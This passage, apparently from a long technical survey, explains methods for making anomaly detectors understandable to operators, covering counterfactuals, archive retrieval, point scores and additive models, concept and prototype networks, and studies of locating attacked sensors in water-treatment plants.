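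The optimisation does not guarantee that the altered input could exist. Another network in the paper predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance test and their race, which the data record as 0 or 1. With an ordinary distance measure, the search produced a student whose race was 0.3. When the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, it produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The weighted distance fixed most of these problems, and in the diabetes example the researchers also kept every value within the range of the training data.

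However, limits on single values aren't enough, because features depend on each other. Pressures in connected water pipes rise and fall together, so a counterfactual that lowers one pressure and leaves its neighbours unchanged may describe an impossible state. Images pose a harder problem, because the smallest change that flips an image network's output is often a faint scatter of altered pixels that people can barely see. To a radiologist, the altered scan would look the same as the original, despite the different diagnosis. Researchers who study attacks on networks call such a change an adversarial perturbation and use it to fool the networks.

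Newer methods therefore restrict the search to a set of possible inputs, usually written Ω:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ in Ω, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

In *PACE* (2026), rules about the subject area define Ω, and the distance is the number of features changed. *GradCFA* (2026) lets users state which features may change and within what limits, for example that a person's age can go up but not down. It also favours counterfactuals that resemble real records. For vibration and other signals recorded over time, *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) describes methods that alter only one continuous stretch of the recording. All these methods are only as good as their rules. An engineer who forgets a constraint will get counterfactuals that violate it, and these may still look reasonable.

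*Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues, 2025) presents counterfactuals designed for water utility staff. The system learns to estimate the pressure at each sensor from the other sensors' readings, and detects an event from the gap between estimate and measurement. It then calculates which readings would have had to be different, and by how much, for it to detect no event. A second model, trained on events simulated in a digital copy of the network, uses this pattern of changes to distinguish leaks from faulty sensors. Operators can also see how the pattern would have had to differ for the system to reach another diagnosis, which helps if they suspect a broken sensor when the system reports a leak.

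Several counterfactuals are often equally valid, as with the login alert. Artelt and colleagues note that it is then unclear which, or how many, to present. A common solution is to show a few that differ from each other as much as possible.

### Similar cases from the archive

Clinicians often reason from earlier patients, and software can find similar cases for them. *Content-based image retrieval* searches an archive by appearance instead of keywords. A neural network converts each archived image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images the network treats as alike have similar lists. For a new image, the program computes the embedding, measures its distance to every stored one, and shows the few nearest images with their confirmed diagnoses.

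*On Image Search in Histopathology* (2024) explains how pathologists can use image search to compare a tissue sample with known cases, check the quality of diagnoses and train beginners. *On Validation of Search & Retrieval of Tissue Images in Digital Pathology* (2024) describes it as particularly valuable for rare conditions, where written records may not describe a comparable case. But the archive also has few examples of a rare condition, and the program always returns the nearest matches, even if none is similar to the sample. Showing the distance between each match and the sample would help.

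Retrieving similar earlier cases explains a detector's alarm only if the search uses the detector's own embeddings. The results then show which cases the detector treats as similar to the new one. If a flagged head scan retrieves several scans of calcium deposits, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the flag. Results from a separate network may be just as useful for the diagnosis, but they don't explain why the detector raised the alarm.

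The method also depends on the network measuring similarity in a medically relevant way. Two samples may match in colour and staining while the pathologist cares about the shape of the glands. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) tested tools that let pathologists indicate which kind of similarity mattered at that moment. The pathologists found the refined results more useful for diagnosis and trusted the algorithm more, and their accuracy did not fall. Some also used the tools to probe the algorithm and work out whether a mistake was the algorithm's or their own, a use the researchers had not planned.

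Unlike the other methods, retrieval can add facts that were not in the input, because each archived case comes with its outcome. An SOC could retrieve old alerts in the same way. If colleagues had traced nine of the ten most similar alerts to the company's own security scans, the analyst would learn that these scans trigger alerts like the new one, which dividing the score among the inputs could not show.

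### Choosing a method

Rastogi and colleagues illustrate several methods on one line from a server's log, which records a failed password for an invalid user named "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. LIME would highlight "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin". SHAP would assign high numbers to "invalid user", "admin" and the address. Grad-CAM would shade the parts of the line containing the user name and the address, and integrated gradients would give weight to the user name, the address and "Failed password". LEMNA, a method designed for security, would pick out much the same parts.

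An experienced analyst would have noticed all of this in the log line. She would next want to know whose computer it is, because addresses beginning with 192.168 belong to private networks and the attempt therefore probably came from inside the organisation. No attribution can identify the computer's owner. For inputs as short as this one, a different attribution method would hardly help, but a counterfactual or a set of similar past alerts might. Attributions are more useful when an input has hundreds of features or a million pixels and the operator doesn't know where to look.

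The practical differences are as follows, with a typical application in each sector:

| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Computing cost per case | Medicine | Industry | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which pieces mattered near this case? | Inputs and outputs | Thousands of runs | Symptoms, image patches | Machine sounds | Words in a log |
| SHAP | How much did each feature add to the score? | Inputs and outputs; the trees, for TreeSHAP | Very high if exact; under a second for many tree models | Test results, image regions | Machine sounds, sensor readings | Network traffic |
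| Integrated gradients | Why this score and not the baseline's? | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient steps | Retinal photographs | Photographs of castings | Logs read by a neural network |
| Grad-CAM | Where is the evidence for this finding? | Last convolutional layer and gradients | One run and part of a backward pass | X-rays and other scans | Casting and surface defects | Logs read by a convolutional network |
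| Counterfactual | What small change would cancel the alarm? | Inputs and outputs; gradients speed up the search | One search, often many runs | Risk scores | Leaks, bearing faults | Login and traffic alerts |
| Similar cases | Which past cases are most like this one? | The detector's embeddings, to explain the detector | One run and an archive search | Tissue samples | Past fault records | Past alerts and their outcomes |

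## Can the detector itself be made readable?

The analyst learned more from the table of four scores for the login alert than from most of the post-hoc explanations computed from it. A readable model likewise lets an operator inspect the whole detector, though what the operator can check depends on the kind of model.

### Point scores and rule lists

Doctors already use hundreds of point scores. They add up a few points for a patient's findings and look up the risk in a table. Traditionally, experts chose the points or rounded the weights of a larger statistical model. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, let a program called RiskSLIM search for the best points directly. It minimises

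(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ sᵢ)) + C × (number of findings used)

Here sᵢ is the total score of patient i, including a constant that sets the baseline risk. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the predicted event happened and −1 if it didn't, and n is the number of patients. The sum grows when scores and outcomes disagree, and C is the penalty for each extra finding. The points must be small whole numbers, which makes the search much harder than ordinary training. But if the program finishes, it has proved that no other score within the same limits gives a lower total.

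Working with Massachusetts General Hospital, Ustun and Rudin used 5,427 recordings of brain activity from 41 hospitals to build a score called 2HELPS2B. It estimates the risk that an intensive-care patient will have a seizure in the next 24 hours:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any of the standard patterns repeats more than twice a second | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges (isolated abnormal spikes) | 1 |
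| Any of three particular periodic or rhythmic patterns | 1 |
| A pattern has fast or sharp activity on top of it | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A total of 0 means a risk below 5%, 1 means 12%, 2 means 27%, 3 means 50%, 4 means 73%, 5 means 88%, and anything higher means more than 95%. A patient with earlier seizures and brief rhythmic discharges scores 3, so her risk is 50%. If her doctor learns that the "earlier seizure" was really a faint, he can subtract a point and read off 27%.

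The clinicians could also impose conditions before training, for instance that earlier seizures must never lower the risk. A version they requested with at most four findings and several other restrictions had an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.819 for the score above. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has a seizure above a random one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) They could therefore see how much accuracy they would lose by using the simpler version.

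*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the score to 670 shorter recordings from a hospital in Taiwan. Twenty-six of the 218 recordings that scored 1 preceded a seizure within 24 hours, which matches the table's prediction of 12%. The study used old records, so it supports the score's accuracy but doesn't show that doctors decide better with it.

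A rule list is even simpler. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from one Florida county, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, nearly three quarters of forms with 130 entries will contain an error.

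Rule lists can change their predictions abruptly at a cutoff, however. A 23-year-old with two earlier offences gets the opposite prediction when he turns 24, although little else about him has changed.

### Additive models: one curve per feature

Many risks change gradually with a measurement such as age or temperature. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

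log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the event happens, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the height of feature j's curve at this patient's value. An operator can see from a curve how the model treats, for example, every temperature from 32 to 42 °C. For a single patient, she can see how much each feature added to the log-odds. SHAP, the usual alternative, also gives one number per feature, but here the numbers are the terms the model actually adds up to make its prediction.

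The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds the curves out of small decision trees. Training repeatedly cycles through the features, at each step adding a tree that uses only one feature and corrects part of the remaining error. The software then merges each feature's trees into one curve. Next, it searches the remaining error for pairs of features that matter jointly and adds a term fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) for each of the most useful pairs. People can inspect each of these terms as a small heat map.

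The login alert shows why the pairs are needed. Suppose the curves reproduce the detector's scores for a login with neither feature (0.10), with only the new country (0.20) and with only the failed logins (0.30). The new country then adds 0.81 to the log-odds and the failed logins add 1.35. With the curves alone, a login with both features scores 0.49, just below the alarm threshold of 0.50. A pair term of 2.23 raises the score to the correct 0.90 and shows the analyst that the combination triggered the alarm.

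EBM's search can still miss a pair of features that are highly informative together, because it gives low priority to features that show almost no effect individually (Krishnamoorthy, 2026, *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*).

### How a readable model exposed the asthma problem

The asthma case that Alex London discussed is the most famous success of readable models. In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of the features.

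But one of the other models consisted of readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, but it arose because asthmatic patients usually received intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld that care from them.

The team assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care. The project went ahead with logistic regression, in which an engineer could change the weight for asthma directly.

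In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained an additive model with ten pair terms. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843), random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849). The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. According to a later conference talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rules from the 1990s had missed the chest-pain pattern. A readable model shows only what it has learned itself, and another model trained on the same data may have learned more.

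The curves also exposed a quirk in the data. The model treated all heart rates between 40 and 120 alike, and the researchers found no recorded values in that range. Hospital staff had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

An expert can delete a faulty term or redraw its curve without retraining the model. But the data don't show what the corrected curve should look like, because few asthmatic patients went without intensive care, so she has to rely on medical knowledge. Whether a term needs correcting depends on how the model is used. The original model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under normal care (Caruana, 2022).

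This is good evidence that readable models help people debug. Researchers found a dangerous pattern before any patient was harmed, and the additive model revealed others that the earlier team had overlooked. But this isn't evidence about operators' decisions, because the people who found the problems were specialists examining a whole model at leisure, and they already knew about the asthma pattern when they trained the 2015 version. Caruana and colleagues didn't test whether emergency doctors who saw the curves would send the right patients home or notice a misleading term while treating one patient.

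Caruana and colleagues also warn against treating the curves as causal. In their model, the risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump, but a curve can also change shape because of correlated features or chance. A model's size also limits how much of it anyone can check. Their second model, which predicts readmission to hospital, has more than 4,000 terms, so they showed only the six that added most to each patient's risk.

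### Prototypes and named concepts in images

A curve for each pixel would be useless, because a single pixel means almost nothing. 2HELPS2B avoids this problem because a neurologist first reads the raw brain signal and reports a few findings, which the readable part then uses. Readable image models are designed to have a network do the neurologist's job in a form that people can check.

A *prototype network* classifies a new image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. Rudin describes a version that she developed with Chen, Li and colleagues. During training, the network selects typical patches, or prototypes, for each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then measures how similar each region of a new photograph is to each prototype, and a weighted sum of the similarities decides the class. The user sees the matching regions side by side. A radiologist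 could check in the same way whether a suspicious spot resembles the bleed from an earlier case.

The network calculates its answer from these similarities, so the explanation is faithful in that sense. But it computes similarity from its own internal numbers, which may not match what people see. A radiologist may think that two patches match in shape when the network matched their brightness. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes people can hardly see, including traces of image compression, can strongly alter the similarity scores. The display shows that the network scored two patches as similar but not which features produced the score, so the radiologist has to guess.

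In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, a network first predicts findings that people have named, and a second, usually simple, model predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. In one of their examples, the findings include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space on a knee X-ray, and the diagnosis is the severity of arthritis. A doctor can check each finding against the image. If the network has wrongly reported a bone spur, she can correct that entry and see how the diagnosis changes. However, experts have to spend a lot of time labeling the findings on the training images, and the second model probably can't use any helpful signs they didn't name.

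In practice it isn't always lost, because the first stage usually outputs probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. Suppose a bleed detector outputs "bright area: 0.81" for scans from one machine and "bright area: 0.84" for scans from another. A radiologist would read both as "probably yes", but the second stage can use the difference to tell the machines apart. Researchers call this *leakage*. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in 2021 with handwritten digits, using two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For digits that were neither, the concept scores should have been useless, yet a second model could use them to tell odd digits from even ones much better than chance.

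Leakage makes the explanation incomplete, since the diagnosis depends on information that isn't among the concepts shown on the screen. It also makes corrections less reliable, because replacing 0.81 with "yes" removes the hidden information too. Developers can reduce leakage by rounding every concept to yes or no, but this often lowers accuracy. Even then, a large set of concepts can carry extra information in its pattern of errors. These flaws matter more because Ud Din and colleagues found several studies in which concept-based and example-based explanations were associated with better results for clinicians.

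TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a post-hoc method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018, looks for named concepts in a finished network without changing it. To find out whether a bleed detector responds to scanner streaks, an engineer runs images with streaks and random images without them through the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction in one layer's numbers that separates the two sets. The TCAV score is the share of bleed scans whose "bleed" score would rise if those numbers moved slightly toward the streak images.

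A high TCAV score suggests that the network is sensitive to streaks in general, which would worry the hospital that uses it, but it doesn't show that a streak caused a particular alarm. A concept bottleneck has to base its diagnosis on the named concepts, apart from leakage. TCAV examines networks without that constraint, and can only test them for concepts that somebody thought to try.

### Physical invariants and detection rules

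Industrial plants and security teams have long used readable detectors that people write by hand. In a plant, these are often *invariants*, relationships that hold as long as everything works. If a valve is shut, the flow through it is zero. For a water tank with straight sides,

area × rate of change of level = inflow − outflow

If a tank has an area of 2 square metres, with 3 cubic metres of water an hour flowing in and 1 flowing out, the level should rise by 1 metre an hour. If the level sensor shows no change, either water is escaping or one of the three instruments is wrong. The operator immediately knows which relationship failed and where to look, which she wouldn't learn from an anomaly score.

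Somebody has to write these rules, and even the valve rule is harder to write than it looks. Sensors are noisy, so "zero" needs a tolerance. The flow takes a few seconds to stop after the valve closes. The rule may not apply during maintenance, and engineers have to revise it if they reroute the pipe. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, a study of detectors for industrial control systems, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) note that rules require engineering effort and knowledge of the process. Models built from physical equations work best where the equations describe the system closely, as with power grids and robot movements. Researchers have also developed software that derives rules from plant data. This saves work, but some of the rules may only reflect coincidences in the months the data covers.

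Invariants also miss anything they weren't written to catch. If an attacker falsifies the level, inflow and outflow readings consistently, the tank equation still holds, as it does when a pump has a worn bearing. A model that sorts events into known fault types has the same weakness because someone must define the expected faults in advance, as Fung and colleagues point out.

Security rules work similarly. A rule might raise an alarm when one address has 20 failed logins within five minutes, followed by a successful one. An analyst can understand this at once, but so can an attacker, who may stop at 19 or spread the attempts over many addresses. An intruder with a stolen password won't trigger the rule. Teams therefore add anomaly detectors, which can catch new kinds of event. They can also combine the two by using the results of hand-written rules as inputs to an anomaly detector.

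Readable rules don't guarantee that people understand the alarms. When Moosmann and colleagues tested analysts on alerts from hand-written rules, the analysts often couldn't justify their correct decisions. An analyst may know exactly which condition an event met and still not know why the event matters in her organisation.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models wherever possible. She objects to post-hoc explanations mainly because they can't be completely faithful to the original model. If an explanation reproduced everything the model computes, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which.

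This objection is strong against simplified copies of a model, such as LIME's, but weaker against explanations that make a narrower claim. For example, "Without the failed logins, the score would have been 0.20" can be exactly true of a detector without describing the rest of its behavior, and one run of the detector without those logins is enough to check it.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When the features are meaningful, she says, simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. In theory, she argues, this is because many different models often fit limited data almost equally well. She calls these models the *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. That is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists for a given task or that anyone can find it. She adds that reading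 a model helps people improve the data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting problems that the researchers noticed in the results helped much more.

Recent comparisons on tables of data partly support her. Krishnamoorthy tested models on 24 real tables:

| Model | Readable? | Mean AUC | Parts to inspect |
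|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | Yes | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | No | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit (weighted rules) | Yes | 0.9003 | 133 |

EBM is practically as accurate as the boosted trees. Although it is no smaller than XGBoost, each of its parts belongs to a curve for one feature or a map for two, so people can look at the parts together. The much shorter RuleFit model is slightly less accurate.

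Other comparisons are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. After tuning, EBM scored 1292 and LightGBM 1532, so LightGBM would win about four comparisons in five. Elo doesn't measure the size of each win, but LightGBM also came closer to the best method for each table, which on average had 14.4% less error than EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduced a more flexible additive model, which matched or beat XGBoost on 3 tables and lost on 11. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), however, EBM came out ahead of XGBoost on the regression tables, where the task is to predict a quantity.

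Boosted trees are also no longer the strongest competitors. Developers now train large neural networks on many tables and then apply them to new ones, and these *tabular foundation models* are not readable. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by September 2026 foundation models and automated systems that tune and combine many models held all of TabArena's top ten places. A November ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026) also has foundation models at the top. Rudin's claim that the methods differ little in performance is therefore harder to defend now than it was in 2018.

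Readable models also take more work to choose. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 tables of data. EBM and a method that searches for short formulas did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, which is what most detectors do. Models designed to be very compact took much longer to train.

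There is less evidence for Rudin's view when the data are images or raw signals. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that deep networks generally perform best where data is plentiful, and that additive models lose accuracy where many features act in combination, as pixels do. Rudin reports that prototype networks were nearly as accurate as the networks they were built from. But a prototype network is still a deep network up to its last step, so only part of its calculation is readable.

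Two detectors with nearly equal AUCs can still differ in ways that matter to operators. In the earlier example with a million network events, the detector flagged 0.1% of harmless events, and 9% of its alarms were real. If a readable replacement caught the same attacks but flagged 0.2% of harmless events, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real. Yet adding 0.1 percentage points to the false-alarm rate at every setting lowers the AUC by at most 0.001, which is less than the gap between LightGBM and EBM in Krishnamoorthy's test.

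Rudin proposes banning unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her milder alternative would only require organisations that introduce an unreadable model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. The milder version is easier to defend on present evidence, provided the comparison uses the false-alarm rate at which the hospital, plant or SOC will run the detector.

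## Can an explanation find the faulty machine or the attacked sensor?

Unlike a broken plant rule, an anomaly detector's alarm doesn't show the operator where to look, so she needs an explanation that identifies one part among dozens. Researchers can test whether an explanation does this by staging an attack on a plant, because they know which sensor's readings they falsified.

### From prediction errors to an alarm

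Most of the detectors in these tests are neural networks that forecast. The network takes the latest readings from every sensor and actuator (a part that acts on the process, such as a valve or pump) and predicts the next reading of each. The error for component j is

sⱼ = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

where xⱼ is the actual reading and x̂ⱼ the predicted one, both rescaled so that a pressure and a temperature are comparable. The detector then averages the errors of all d components:

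E = (1/d) Σ sⱼ

It raises an alarm when E passes a threshold. Developers often set the threshold from normal data, for instance at a level that E stays below 99.95% of the time. With one reading a second, a normal plant still sets off the alarm for about 43 seconds a day.

It also assumes that the plant keeps behaving as it did during training. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested five detectors on recordings from a water-treatment plant, using a version of E that allows for how much each error normally varies. They set thresholds so that 99% of the normal training readings fell below them. On later recordings, four of the detectors flagged 78 to 80% of the normal readings. The fifth, which derives a model of the process from normal operation, flagged 1.3%. Refitting the description of "normal" to recent data helped some detectors and harmed others, partly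 because data from a long attack can end up being treated as normal. A list of suspect sensors is little help to an operator if most alarms are false.

Even a real alarm doesn't show where the problem is, because the detector averages the errors across components. The obvious remedy is to rank the components by their raw errors sⱼ, largest first. This ranking takes almost no computation and is faithful to the detector, since it uses the same errors that the detector averaged, but it can still send the operator to the wrong place.

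Suppose an attacker falsifies a tank's level reading so that the tank seems rather empty. The controller responds as designed and opens the inlet valve, and water flows through the pipe behind it. With made-up numbers, the detector's errors might look like this:

| Component | Predicted | Actual | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Flow after the valve | 0.1 | 1.9 | 3.24 |
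| Tank level (falsified) | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.64 |
| Pump speed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Outlet pressure | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The average is 1.58, so a threshold of 1 produces an alarm. An operator who starts at the top of the list will inspect a valve that is working properly. Before the valve moved, the level had the largest error, but the average was only about 0.13, so there was no alarm.

Fung and colleagues describe a real attack of this kind. The attackers raised a chemical sensor's reading, which caused the plant to shut down its reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's own error was too small to trigger an alarm. The detector reacted more than 100 seconds later, when other readings had also drifted.

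### Testing the rankings on known attacks

Early reports were encouraging. Kravchik and Shabtai found the attacked component among the few largest errors in eight of the ten attacks they examined on the water-treatment plant. Hwang and Lee, who also used SHAP, reported success with the three largest errors, but tested only two attacks.

Fung and colleagues ran a much larger test. They used recordings from two working water plants in Singapore that serve as research testbeds, one for treating water and one for distributing it. The plants' operators had staged 47 attacks. Some of these changed several components at once, so they contain 67 separate manipulations. The researchers also manipulated sensors and actuators in a simulated chemical plant, which gave them 89 usable cases and a total of 156 for the main comparison. (The 286 simulated anomalies they published include further, stealthier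 manipulations.)

Their measure, AvgRank, is the attacked component's position in the list divided by the number of components, averaged over all cases. Lower is better, and a random order would give about 0.5. In the tank example, the level comes third out of five and scores 0.6.

They ranked components by raw error at the moment of the alarm, for five detectors:

| Detector | Attacked component first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | AvgRank |
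|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR (linear forecast) | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD (statistical) | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN (neural network) | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU (neural network) | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

These results are far better than chance but well short of eight in ten. In a plant with 50 components, an AvgRank of 0.141 means the attacked component ranks seventh on average. AR and PASAD probably did worst because they model each component separately, so they cannot link a falsified level reading to the valve that responds normally to it.

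Attribution methods should be able to make that connection. Fung and colleagues adapted eight of them, including SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and a simple counterfactual test. Because SHAP and LIME explain a single output and the detector predicts every component, the researchers applied them to the component with the largest error. In the tank example, SHAP would explain the prediction for the valve and might lead back to the level.

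The researchers first tested the methods under artificial conditions in which a change to one component was the only source of error. For one network on the treatment plant's data, ranking components by raw error put the changed one in about 16th place. The three best methods, SHAP, LEMNA and a plain gradient method, put it between second and fourth. The plain gradient method multiplies each input by the slope of the total error. Integrated gradients did worse than this plain version, probably because no single baseline represents a plant's normal operation.

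LEMNA is a relative of LIME that Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, designed for security software. Instead of LIME's single weighted sum, it fits a mixture of several, which can follow a bend in the detector's behaviour that a single one would cut across. It also restricts the weights β:

Σ |βⱼ| ≤ S₁ and Σ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ S₂

The limit S₁ keeps the list of important features short, and S₂ pushes neighbouring features towards similar weights. S₂ suits program code because several bytes in a row can form one instruction. Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a detector of malicious PDF files and on a network that finds where functions begin in a program. LEMNA matched both models more closely than existing methods did. This is evidence that LEMNA is faithful to the models, but it doesn't show that LEMNA can locate an attack.

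### Why the timing matters

On real and simulated attacks, all three methods did worse than raw errors when Fung and colleagues applied them at the moment of the alarm. The researchers then repeated the calculation with the 50 readings that began when the attack did. The table gives the AvgRank for both timings:

| Method | CNN: at alarm | CNN: from start | GRU: at alarm | GRU: from start | LSTM: at alarm | LSTM: from start |
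|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Gradient | 0.257 | 0.164 | 0.221 | 0.150 | 0.248 | 0.192 |
| SHAP | 0.224 | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.139 | 0.214 | 0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.246 | 0.112 | 0.242 | 0.083 | 0.236 | 0.107 |

The paper concludes that attribution methods outperform raw errors if they start when the attack does. In these figures, though, only LEMNA is clearly better, while SHAP and the gradient method perform about as well as raw errors.

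The detectors process 50 readings at a time. If the alarm comes 10 seconds after the anomaly starts, 40 of those readings are still normal, so an attribution has little to go on. If it comes after several minutes, the whole plant has reacted. The best time for an alarm is in between, but only 31 of the three networks' 302 detections came 50 to 99 seconds after the start.

Early alarms were the bigger problem. For the CNN, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.388 on attacks detected within 50 seconds, 0.122 on those detected in the next 50, and 0.096 on later ones. Raw errors were also least accurate on the early group. These groups contain different attacks, so timing may not explain the whole difference. The study also counted any alarm during an attack as a detection, so some of the earliest detections may have been false alarms that coincided with an attack by chance.

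In practice, nobody knows when an attack started, so Fung and colleagues suggest that an engineer go back to the stored readings after an incident and try several starting points. Attributions might even help with attacks that the detector missed, though someone would first have to suspect an attack. With the right starting point, LEMNA ranked the attacked component about as well in missed attacks as in detected ones (0.106 and 0.112 for the CNN, where lower is better). Ranking by raw errors was much worse for missed attacks (0.334) than for detected ones (0.164).

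### Harder targets, and a combined method

Accuracy also depends on what the attacker manipulates. These are the AvgRanks for the CNN, calculated from the start of the attack:

| Method | Sensor | Adjustable actuator | On/off actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Gradient | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

All the methods perform poorly on valves and pumps that are either on or off, probably because they treat "on" and "off" as points on a continuous scale. Their calculations then include in-between states that these devices never have.

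Small manipulations were harder to locate than large ones, which an operator may well spot without help. Attacks on several components at once raised LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN from 0.070 to 0.252. An attacker can also change a reading gradually. In five simulated cases, the CNN took 200 seconds on average to detect a sudden change and 1,232 seconds to detect a gradual one that reached the same value. LEMNA's AvgRank at the alarm was 0.117 for the sudden changes and 0.551 for the gradual ones, and the second figure is no better than a random ordering would give. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the other two networks showed the same pattern.

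Because the methods fail in different situations, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. They put the raw error, gradient and LEMNA scores on a common scale and added them up:

score = raw error + β × (gradient + LEMNA)

β is 1 for sensors. For actuators, where raw errors do badly, the best values were between 1.5 and 3.25. The combination beat each individual method, even when the calculation started from the alarm, and it worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers chose β using the same attacks they report results on, so the gain might be smaller at a new plant. But a plain average, with β equal to 1 for both sensors and actuators, also beat the individual methods.

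Would a list this imperfect be any use? Fung and colleagues asked seven people who work with industrial control systems, most of them in security or engineering roles. Some complained that false alarms already sent them on "wild goose chases". The researchers showed them a sample list from the treatment plant and asked how useful it would be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), if it left out the attacked component in a given share of attacks:

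| Components shown | High miss rate | Medium miss rate | Low miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (misses 70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

The high miss rates roughly match those of raw-error ranking, and the medium ones match those of the combined method. On average, the participants rated a list of all 34 components, which can't miss anything, at 2.43, so they preferred no filtering to any list that performed like raw-error ranking. They found a list of 20 components moderately useful if it was as accurate as the combined method. The seven participants were giving opinions about hypothetical lists and didn't have to find a fault.

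### Later tests in water plants

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, tried to improve on SHAP and LEMNA by accounting for pairs of components. Like LIME, their method fits a simple model to altered copies of the input, but the model also has a term for each pair:

ŷ = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Here ŷ is the simple model's output, b is a constant and wᵢ is the weight of component i alone. Each component also has a short list of numbers, vᵢ. Multiplying two components' lists gives the weight of the pair, so the program doesn't have to learn a separate weight for every pair. In one attack on two chemical sensors, the method gave high weights to both sensors and to the pair. To rank the components, the method incorporates the pair weights into one score per component.

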